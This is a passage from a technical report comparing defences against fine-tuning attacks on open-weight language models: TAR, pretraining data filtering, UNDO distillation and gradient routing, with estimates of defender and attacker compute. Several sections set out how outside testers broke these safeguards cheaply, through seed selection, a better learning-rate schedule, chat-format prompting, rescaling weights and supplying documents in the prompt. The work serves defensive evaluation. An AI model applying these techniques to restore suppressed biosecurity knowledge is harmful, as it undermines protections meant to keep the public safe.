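Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps using biology text held out from training. Each time, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for a while and then fell. Longer inner loops made the plateau higher and longer. They conclude that a developer can use more compute to gain robustness, and that the 64-step version was a compromise between robustness and efficiency.

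This is the kind of test needed here, but the paper describes the trend without giving the length of each plateau, and an upward trend is much weaker than a claim of proportional returns. The last column of the table shows how long the plateaus from the shorter inner loops would need to have been if resistance grew in proportion to compute, using the 64-step model's reliable plateau of 500 steps as the reference point. The table assumes that all four versions had 750 outer updates and tested every fourth point.

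| Inner-loop steps | Defender's compute (FLOP) | Plateau if returns are proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | about 70 steps |
| 16 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 130 steps |
| 32 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | about 250 steps |
| 64 | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 500 steps |

The published results show the direction of the effect but not its rate. Tamirisa and colleagues don't mention repeating this experiment, and the 64-step model's results vary between runs after step 500, so a single curve could easily be misleading about the longest plateaus. A loss plateau is also only indirect evidence about WMDP scores.

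If the returns were proportional and stayed that way, the defender would need about 120 FLOP for each FLOP of attack that the model withstands. Using as much compute for TAR as for pretraining would then protect against attacks of up to 0.8% of T. Protecting against an attacker who uses a third of T, the Commission's threshold for a significant modification, would take 40 times the model's pretraining compute. The experiment stops at 64 steps, so it gives little reason to expect the trend to continue anywhere near that far.

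Early versions of TAR failed against attacks that trained on retain-set and forget-set text in turn. Adding a 64-step attack of this type to the simulated set improved resistance without increasing the number of simulated steps. It cut the average score after all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%, and the score after attacks of this type from 58.7% to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time. It also means that protection depends heavily on whether the developer anticipated the attack, which more compute can't guarantee.

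The other change was to raise λ_TR, the weight on tamper resistance, from 1 to 4. This made the model more resistant, lowering its average score after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on the general questions from 62.5% to 54.7%.

### The price in ability

Tamirisa and colleagues measure general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, excluding subjects related to the one they suppress. The biosecurity safeguard lowered Llama's score from 67.3% to 54.7%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost 12.6 of its 42.3 points above chance, or about 30%. The chemistry safeguard lowered the score by 11.7 points and the cybersecurity safeguard by 7.5.

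Multiple-choice tests understate the damage. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests the released biosecurity model on a wider range of tasks.

| Test | Ordinary model | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
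| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

All figures are percentages. The model could still often pick the right letter on multiple-choice questions, but it frequently wrote nonsense when it had to write its own answer. Many of its answers to 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", were garbled. It also became more willing to answer harmful requests outside biology, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of its refusal training. A developer could not sensibly release this model as a general assistant, however well it resisted tampering.

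The model can still learn other subjects. Fine-tuning on economics text raised its economics score by 5 points, while its biosecurity score rose by only 2. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that ordinary users would have to keep text resembling the forget set out of their data. Attacks that failed to restore the hazardous knowledge also left the model with poor general ability, and a biology student's fine-tuning run could presumably damage it in the same way.

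### The refusal version

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to protect refusals. The simulated attacker trains the model on harmful answers, and the outer loop adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model still prefers a refusal to the harmful answer. This run was much shorter, with 100 outer updates and 6,400 simulated steps.

The defender used about 38 times as many steps as the refusal attacks described earlier, which took about 170. The defender's batches were twice as large, so the ratio in conversations is 76. The outer loop also works with pairs of answers, and the developers finished with 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning to repair the model's general ability. Including both raises the ratio to about 116, or 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the defender against 1.3 × 10¹⁷ for the attacker at 500 tokens per conversation. This calculation assumes, as before, a test of every fourth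 point.

All that compute added very little protection. After the attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before the attacks, it was less safe than the ordinary model, complying with 31.4% of harmful requests against 14.7%, and its conversation score had dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A model that complies with almost two thirds of harmful requests has in practice lost its safeguard, so 116 is a reasonable minimum for D/A.

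### What outside testers found

Qi and colleagues did not test the refusal version of TAR, because its reported benefit was marginal, and concentrated on biosecurity. They kept to the limits TAR's developers had set, under which the attacker may only fine-tune the model and has a small budget. Their attacks lasted 1,000 steps, well below the 5,000 that the original paper claimed TAR could resist.

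Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the original attacks five times each, using different seeds, the numbers that determine the random order of training examples in fine-tuning. According to the original paper, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45%. In the repeats, each attack exceeded 60% at least once, so the best runs recovered at least three quarters of what the safeguard had removed (calculated here using 70.5% for the ordinary model). The published results fell within the range of the repeats, so they were not wrong, but an attacker can run the same program five times and keep the best model.

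Qi and colleagues then made small adjustments to the attack. Replacing the original team's custom training code with a widely used public library made the attacks more reliable. Changing the learning-rate schedule also helped, and the attack then largely recovered the model's score every time. They found this schedule by examining why the other attacks sometimes failed. In the failed runs, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps and the loss shot up. They suspect that the huge updates wrecked the model before it could learn anything, which fits the poor general ability that Tamirisa and colleagues saw after failed attacks. With the new schedule, the loss no longer shot up early on and fell smoothly towards zero. The entropy loss was meant to fix a defence that worked only in the first few steps, but TAR may still have a version of that weakness.

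The training had not removed the knowledge, either. Fine-tuning on retain-set text alone, which should not teach the model anything from the forget set, also restored most of the biosecurity score. RepNoise had the same problem. Its developers had reported more than 90% refusals after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones restored much of the harmful behaviour.

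An attacker did not need to fine-tune the first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released. The model scored about 25% on the WMDP questions in the standard format, which compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45%.

Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. Most of the attacks were variants of fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and which the TAR developers had found to be effective. An average can almost completely hide a few successful attacks, though an attacker needs only one. In a hypothetical case where two of the 26 attacks in the revised paper restored the full 70.5% and the other 24 averaged about 32%, the overall average would be the reported 35.2%, which looks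 like a good defence. Qi and colleagues advise testers, in a checklist in the 2025 version of their paper, to report a defence's worst result over several seeds.

### The reply and the corrected ratio

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the main findings and traced them to two faults. One was that the first model's retain set contained a good deal of forget-set material, which explained the high score in chat format. They cleaned the data and trained a new model that no longer had this weakness but garbled harmless biology. The results above for repeated seeds, schedules and retain-set training come from this corrected model.

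The second fault was in the data-shuffling software, which replaced the researchers' seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented their examples in orders that the defender had already trained against. The variation after step 500 appeared only once the researchers had fixed this. Tamirisa and colleagues reran their tests at 500 steps with three seeds per attack. In the version published at a 2025 conference, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, where the earlier abstract had said thousands.

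The narrower claim is much easier to defend. Qi and colleagues compare it with the rating of burglary safes, where a TL-15 label means that the safe withstood an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The claim still does not cover LoRA, against which Tamirisa and colleagues themselves report uneven results.

Unlike the original tests, the outside tests include successful attacks, which makes it possible to calculate an actual D/A. The calculation uses 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for D and about 4 FLOP per parameter per token for LoRA. All figures are derived by arithmetic, assuming 256 tokens per sequence.

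| Successful attack on TAR | Attacker's compute (FLOP) | D/A, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, batches of 32, best of five runs | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ | 122 |
| Original attack, batches of 64, best of five runs | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | 61 |
| The same, counting all five runs | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 12 |
| Improved learning-rate schedule | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | 61 |
| LoRA | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ | 91 |

The improved schedule is the best guide because it worked reliably without a lucky seed. Its 1,000 steps used about a millionth of T, or roughly $4 of GPU time, and recovery may well have come before the last step. These are also only the cheapest of the successful attacks tried here. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or internal activations at much lower cost than fine-tuning. Its three test models do not include TAR, whose developers did not try to defend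 against prompts.

TAR takes more compute to attack than LLMU. The attack on LLMU took fewer than 20 steps, or less than ten cents' worth of GPU time at the same prices, and TAR's 500-step plateau against many ordinary fine-tuning runs is a real improvement. But the defender's compute grew by a factor of 50 to 100, depending on how much retain-set text LLMU processed. Moving from LLMU to TAR requires at least 59,000 extra batches from the defender and at most 1,000 from an attacker with a good schedule, so the defender used about 60 more FLOPs for each FLOP added to the attack. The model also lost mathematics and programming ability.

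## Filtering documents out of pretraining data

Fine-tuning on harmless biology text brought back most of the knowledge TAR had suppressed, so that knowledge was still in the model. A developer can instead filter documents on the dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take much more compute than recovering suppressed knowledge.

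*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining language models with and without a filter that removes documents on biology related to weapons. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The models differ only in their data, so a clear difference in how well they resist attack should come from the filter.

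### The blocklist and the classifier

The filter has up to two stages, and the first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model from Meta, picked out specialist terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set and then confirmed that each term was relevant to biological risk. This stage flags every document that contains two or more of the terms, using plain text matching that runs on ordinary processors. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining set.

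On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. In the second stage, a small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, estimates the probability that each flagged document is relevant. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. They removed every flagged document to which the classifier gave a probability above about 1%. Together, the two stages still removed harmless documents, including a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

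Training began with 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by an annealing phase of 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional text. The strong filter uses the blocklist alone in both phases. The weak filter uses the blocklist alone for the web text and adds the classifier in the annealing phase, which lowers the share of annealing documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The end-to-end weak filter uses both the blocklist and the classifier throughout and requires the most compute.

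### Scores before the attack

Test-takers can beat chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. Three language models chose the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed those and used the remaining 868 as their multiple-choice test. In a second test, they give the model each of the four answers separately and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

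| Model | Multiple choice | Answers judged separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| End-to-end weak filter | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

On the second test, the filtered models scored at or near chance. On multiple choice, the strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's score above chance, and the weak filter removed 50% (calculated from the scores). General ability barely changed, with MMLU falling by at most 1.7 points, whereas TAR's biosecurity safeguard had lowered Llama's score by 12.6 points.

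Using more compute for the filter did not suppress more knowledge. On both WMDP tests, the strong filter, which uses only a blocklist, suppressed about as much as the end-to-end filter, which uses a blocklist and a classifier throughout. The classifier did help general ability, as the model averaged 57.4% on four general tests with the end-to-end filter and 55.5% with the blocklist alone.

These models are weak by current standards. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one scored above 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 64.6% on the 868-question test, more than 20 points above the unfiltered model here. An attacker therefore has only 8 or 9 points to regain on multiple choice, and this experiment doesn't show how well the filter would work on a model that would score much higher without it.

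### One attack, several ratios

To attack the models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for two passes through WMDP's biology forget set. That came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, far more than the 1,000 steps in the outside tests of TAR. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. The text was close to ideal for an attacker because WMDP's question writers had drawn on the same papers.

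The appendices report the defender's compute in unusual detail. One training run took 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, or 15,632 GPU-hours on H100 chips. The filter that used the most compute took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% as much. About two thirds of that filter's compute went to generating labels and rewritten documents with Llama to train the classifier, and most of the rest went to running the classifier. Filtering took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s. A $476,000 contract covered all the project's pretraining, which included at least four runs of 500 billion tokens, so that figure is not the price of training one model.

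These figures give at least three ratios, all calculated here.

| Comparison | Defender | Attacker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and attack, in FLOP | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 15 to 21 |
| Filter and attack, in GPU-hours | 2,880 | 34 | 85 |
| Whole training run and attack, in tokens | 550 billion | 305 million | 1,800 |

The first ratio depends on how many FLOP a training token takes. The team measured 8.32 per parameter in their runs instead of the standard 6, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. If the attacker's software does the same, the ratio is 15, and at 6 FLOP it is 21. The choice also changes the filter's share of training compute. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training run takes 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and the filter takes 1.2% of that, slightly above the "less than 1%" that the team reports. The attacks in the main results used the weak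 filter, which took 1.92 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so its ratio is 11 to 15, though the strong filter should have taken less compute than the weak one.

A developer who is about to train a new model should use the ratio in FLOP, because the filter is then the only added compute. This ratio is D/A as defined earlier, with the attack's full budget used as A.

The GPU-hour ratio is closer to what the two sides would pay for hardware, but both of its numbers are uncertain. Filtering took 18% as many GPU-hours as a training run but less than 1% as many FLOP. The blocklist runs on ordinary processors, so the cluster's GPUs may have sat idle for much of the time, and a developer could probably avoid most of that idle time. The attacker's 17 hours on two H200 chips may cover more than one run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats them as the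 total for all four runs and puts a single full run at close to 10 GPU-hours, which would raise the ratio from 85 to about 290. That interpretation is plausible, because at the speed the team measured in pretraining, one full run works out to about 9 GPU-hours.

The relevant ratio is 1,800 for a developer whose model is already trained. Filtering the data can't remove what the model has already learned, so the developer has to train a replacement, and D becomes all of T plus the filter. Repeating only the annealing phase on filtered text would take about 9% of the tokens, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test a model with unfiltered pretraining and filtered annealing. Such a model would probably keep much of what it learned in the first phase. If the original weights are already public, old copies will remain in circulation even after the developer trains a full replacement.

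The attack used about 1/1,800 of T, or 0.055%, which is 500 times the share that was enough to break TAR. Part of the difference is that Meta trained Llama 3 on much more text, which makes any attack on it a smaller share of T. In absolute terms, the attack on the filtered models used about 16 times as many FLOP as the reliable attack on TAR, while the weak filter took about 4 times as many FLOP as TAR. If the filtered models really withstood the attack, this is the first increase in the defender's compute that raised the attacker's compute by a larger factor. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ.

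Another advantage of filtering is that the compute it takes doesn't grow with the size of the language model, because the classifier processes each flagged document only once. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text, would need the same filter, but each token of fine-tuning would take the attacker ten times as much compute. If the larger model also took 305 million tokens to attack, the ratio of the defender's FLOP to the attacker's would fall from between 15 and 21 to about 2 (arithmetic). Refusal training and TAR don't have this advantage, because the defender's compute per token grows with the model just as the attacker's does. A developer can also reuse the filtered documents for later models without running the classifier again.

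### How much the filtered models relearned

The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, but by a lenient standard. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the study, counts a filtered model as tamper-resistant if its WMDP score stays below the baseline after the attack. Every model's score rose during fine-tuning, and the filtered ones ended "noticeably worse" than the baseline. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on the second test before any attack, so a strongly filtered model that climbed from 24.4% to 35% would still pass, even though it would have regained 89% of what the filter removed (10.6 of 11.9 percentage points).

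The true ratios could therefore be higher or lower than those above. For example, if half recovery took only 30 million tokens, the ratio at that level would be about ten times higher.

The comparison with safeguards added after training is better supported, because the team tested both kinds on the same model. They applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, and a small amount of the same fine-tuning brought its score back to the baseline. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which has nothing to do with biological weapons, also undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. That is good evidence that the filtered models lacked much of the knowledge, whereas circuit breaking had only made it hard to reach.

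The researchers had more success with a different kind of attack. They used only 64 optimisation steps to search for a single disturbance to the model's internal activations that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly. This was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple choice but not on the second test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it brought out general tricks for choosing between options. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made the attack less effective.

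The limits of filtering are clearer in biology models that read protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested models trained without viral proteins and their relatives. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and larger models required more compute. Protein models are different enough from language models that the exact amount of compute may not carry over, but the result shows that enough fine-tuning on the missing data can undo a filter.

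### Supplying the missing documents

An attacker can sometimes supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it back into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they could read it.

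Supplying a 300-token abstract with a question adds about 4 × 10¹² FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute for the fine-tuning attack (calculated at 2 FLOP per parameter per token). But the attacker must first find the right document for each question. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool good enough to do this could read the documents without the model, so the model may add little. Each test question could be answered from a single abstract, so the test did not measure whether a model could combine many papers into a plan, which would be a more serious problem.

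Circuit breaking partly protects a filtered model when the answer is in the prompt, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions with abstracts. But no model in the study resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Fine-tuning easily removes circuit breaking, and the filter alone doesn't stop the model from using the documents. Against this attack, the developer's compute for filtering adds little to the resources the attacker needs.

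Filtering also works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them pretrained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was more likely than the unfiltered one to produce harmful answers when the prompt contained examples of them. They suggest that answering a technical question requires precise facts found in a small number of documents, while a tendency to comply requires no special knowledge. If so, a filter can't replace the refusal safeguards described earlier.

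### Relearning after a change of scale

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the fine-tuning results. The unprotected model in their rescaling experiment, described earlier, was this study's unfiltered model. They had slowed its training by rescaling some attention weights without changing any output. They then tried to speed up the training of the model with the strong filter, using a rescaling that took equally little compute.

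They fine-tuned each version on 1,172 WMDP biology questions in 293 updates and tested it on 100 others.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the training questions. On the held-out questions, which are a better test of what a model has learned, it closed 59% of the gap, leaving 6 points (arithmetic). These results are averages of three runs with the training questions in different orders, and the held-out scores had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points.

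If this counts as recovery, it took very little compute. Before any fine-tuning, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set of questions and the strongly filtered one 39.9%, so the rescaled model's 54.0% is above the level needed for full recovery. At an assumed 200 tokens per question, the fine-tuning took about 1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 0.00004% of T. The most compute-intensive filter used about 27,000 times as much, compared with a ratio of 15 to 21 for the longer attack (arithmetic).

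There are good reasons to doubt that it counts. O'Brien and colleagues had the models read scientific papers and then tested them on questions they had not practised. Rosati and colleagues trained on the exam itself, WMDP, including the questions that a model can answer without reading them. A model can learn from such practice that long answers tend to be right, and choosing the longest answer every time scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had tested whether exam practice explained their own results, and found that training on nearly 100,000 documents of other multiple-choice material raised a filtered model's score by only 2 points. But that material came from MMLU, so the model could not have learned WMDP's quirks from it, and they scored the model on the 868 questions that were harder to answer with such shortcuts.

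The held-out test also has only 100 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 5 points, and all three runs used the same questions. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but only ever slowed the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model might also have learned faster with a better scale, which would have preserved some of the gap. They tested the speed-up, like the slowdown, only with plain gradient descent on all the weights.

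In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues say that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once scale is taken into account. Later they limit the conclusion to these runs and this training budget, which is what their evidence supports. Without rescaling, the filtered model still scored about 15 points below the unfiltered one on held-out questions after the same training. But an attacker can rescale the weights with almost no effort, so testing without rescaling may overstate the filter's resistance. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other attacks would probably do better than theirs. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the 305-million-token attack on rescaled models and score them on the 868 questions.

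The theoretical argument in the same paper is stronger than the experiment. Suppose a model has one parameter, a, and answers by multiplying its input by a. The input x is either −1 or +1, and the answer the attacker wants is x itself. The developer filters out every example of this task and releases the model with a = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input and reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's loss is

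$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

Its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. The model learned the task this quickly without ever seeing the filtered data because its structure already suited the task. A real language model that has read ordinary biology may be similarly prepared to learn the dangerous part. The example doesn't show that large models relearn this quickly, but it rules out any general guarantee that rests only on the absence of the data, so evidence that a filter raises A has to come from attacks.

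### Suppressing more during pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information, but this extra work by the defender gave no clear resistance beyond the filter's. They had a language model rewrite the whole forget set in two ways, one subtly wrong and the other close to nonsense, and mixed the results into the annealing phase. On multiple-choice tests, the models learned slightly more slowly under attack, but on the other tests the false documents did not help and often raised the filtered model's score. The team suspects that text that merely sounded like biology helped the model guess.

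A more direct method has had better results. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on filtered data and, between the normal steps, added steps that raise the loss on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. It measured the breaking point as the number of tokens of medical text an attacker needs before the model predicts new medical text as well as an unfiltered model does. At 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models worse at predicting the text they were supposed to keep learning from, but this trade-off improved with model size.

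Whether the suppression lowers D/A depends on how many extra steps the developer adds. The following calculations use invented overheads and assume that the twentyfold increase in A carries over to a larger model and a different subject. If the suppression added 10% to the cost of pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter models above, D would rise from 0.83% of T to about 11%, or 13 times as much, and D/A would fall by about a third. If it added 20%, D would be 25 times as large and D/A would rise by a quarter.

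## Distillation and confining knowledge to removable parameters

To filter the data of a model that is already trained, a developer has to retrain it from scratch, and the filter still lets through any dangerous document that its classifier fails to recognise. Distillation after unlearning avoids the full retraining. It starts from the finished model and uses a fraction of the compute of a training run, and the developer chooses how large a fraction. Gradient routing addresses the problem of missed documents. The developer trains on all the data but steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a small group of parameters, then deletes them before release.

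### Identical outputs, different weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Both models read the same text, and training pushes the student to give every possible next token the probability that the teacher gives it. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}} \ln \frac{p_i^{\text{teacher}}}{p_i^{\text{student}}}$$

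Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned a subject is also slow to relearn it. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean standing in for dangerous knowledge, and another on the English text alone. They then distilled the English-only model into two students, the bilingual model and a model with random weights.

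Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster, while the student that had started from random weights took about as long as the teacher. The same pattern appeared in a 300-million-parameter model made to unlearn multiplication and division. The bilingual student's weights evidently still held much of its Korean, though none of it showed in its outputs. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs.

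A developer can therefore unlearn the subject with a method that takes little compute, then distil the result into fresh weights. Lee and colleagues tried this with RMU, maximum entropy, and a method that raises the loss on the forget set. Every student relearned the subject more slowly than its teacher, and some relearned it nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

The student also copies the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic test, RMU cut the teacher's accuracy to 62% on addition and subtraction and to 6.8% on the operations it was meant to forget, while maximum entropy left accuracy at 80% and 1.3%. The student distilled from the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the one distilled from the maximum entropy model.

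### Choosing how much to pay

Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training from scratch. To make the cost adjustable, Lee and colleagues developed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), in which the developer damages the unlearned model's weights without wiping them completely:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a model, and β sets its scale. With α at 0 the weights don't change, and with α and β both at 1 the developer starts again from random weights. The developer then repairs the damaged copy by distillation, using the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. Distillation stops when the copy reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. More damage takes longer to repair. The noise matters little,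 and shrinking the weights without adding any (β = 0) also works.

Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 and attacked each model with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning, using the best of ten learning rates at each point. They scored resistance on a scale from the unlearned model to the filtered one:

$$\text{resistance} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

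where P is performance on the forgotten task. In the language experiment the score rose roughly in a straight line with distillation compute. In arithmetic it rose steeply at first and then more slowly. By this measure, returns were about level in one task and falling in the other.

That still doesn't show that the attacker's compute grows proportionally, because the score compares what attackers had achieved, not how much compute they needed to reach a fixed level. Two equal rises in the score can correspond to very different numbers of extra attack steps. Lee and colleagues plot the relearning curves but don't list the step at which each model recovered.

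For α = 0.6, the paper does report how much text the repair needed, so a rough comparison with the attack is possible. The figures below are calculated using 8 FLOP per parameter per token for distillation, because the teacher's forward pass adds 2 to the student's usual 6.

| Task | Distillation text, share of pretraining text | D/T | Attack budget, share of T | D divided by attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
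| Forgetting Korean (100M parameters) | 35% | 47% | 0.4% | 114 |
| Forgetting multiplication and division (300M) | 20% | 27% | 2% | 13 |

The last column uses the full 500-step budget for one learning rate rather than a breaking point, so it gives no bound on D/A. Counting all ten learning rates would divide both ratios by ten.

These models trained on very little text, 2 billion tokens for the language model and about 100 million for the arithmetic one, so even a short attack is a noticeable share of T. If a 35% repair were also enough for Llama-3-8B, D would be 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1.9 million at the earlier prices. If the attack still took 8 million tokens, as it did here, the ratio would be around 850,000. The ratio would stay near 114 only if the attacker's token count grew in proportion to the pretraining text, which the experiments don't test.

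At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues put its compute at 60–80% of that retraining, but they count training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher model. When distillation and pretraining batches are the same size, as in the arithmetic task, 60–80% of the steps takes 80–107% of the FLOP, so most of the saving disappears. In the language task, the listed distillation batches are only 60% as large as the pretraining batches, which would more than offset the teacher's compute. The saving in labels is clearer, because UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires classifying all of it.

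One drawback is a loss of ability. In the arithmetic task, unlearning lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%, and a student that just met the 95% threshold would score about 76%.

If a developer was going to distil the model anyway, as many do to produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run, D includes only the unlearning step. For the language model, that was 100 steps on batches of 4 sequences, or about 1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP if each step also used 4 sequences from the retain set. The 500-step attack took five times as much compute (arithmetic). Lee and colleagues used students of the same size as their teachers, so we don't yet know whether a smaller student gains as much resistance.

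### UNDO on a larger model

The most realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and the WMDP questions. UNDO made both RMU and maximum entropy more resistant to seven kinds of fine-tuning attack. But the team could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Google used for pretraining, and the model did not recover from heavy damage.

| α | MMLU after repair |
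|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting used in the main comparisons on the small models, Gemma scored no better than chance, so the researchers used 0.25 instead. At that level, UNDO balanced general ability and resistance about as well as competing methods did, whereas on the small models it had been clearly better. The researchers attribute the weaker result to a lack of compute and of Google's original data, which is plausible, but the results don't show how resistant a 2-billion-parameter model would be at the stronger setting.

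The researchers also ran all the attacks themselves. They searched harder for successful attacks than most developers of defences do, and RepNoise deteriorated badly under the same 500 steps. But TAR had also looked good until outsiders tested it.

### Steering what the model learns

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so that text on a chosen subject changes only the parameters set aside for it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and tried it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They added extra neurons to the model, routed certain words in those stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and repaired the damage with a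 few steps of fine-tuning.

The attack in this experiment used only 64 forget-set stories. When every story had a correct label, data filtering resisted the attack best, and routing did no better than RMU once the researchers allowed for routing's damage to general ability. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering. In a separate test on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 virology-related words. After deletion, repair and 20 steps of retraining on two virology documents, the model's loss on virology text was still 0.18 above its starting value, compared with 0.03 on general text.

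Cloud and colleagues do not report their method's compute penalty, but a later comparison suggests that it was very large. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the original method, and it finished at about the level that a model trained on filtered data reached 20% of the way through training. They traced much of the damage to where the mask acts. The original method blocks the error signal as it passes back through the network, which also distorts the corrections to earlier layers.

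Their own version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It computes all the corrections normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as dangerous updates only the set-aside parameters.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with those parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
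- Unlabelled text, which is most of the data, trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the set-aside parameters to zero.

### The bill for selective gradient masking

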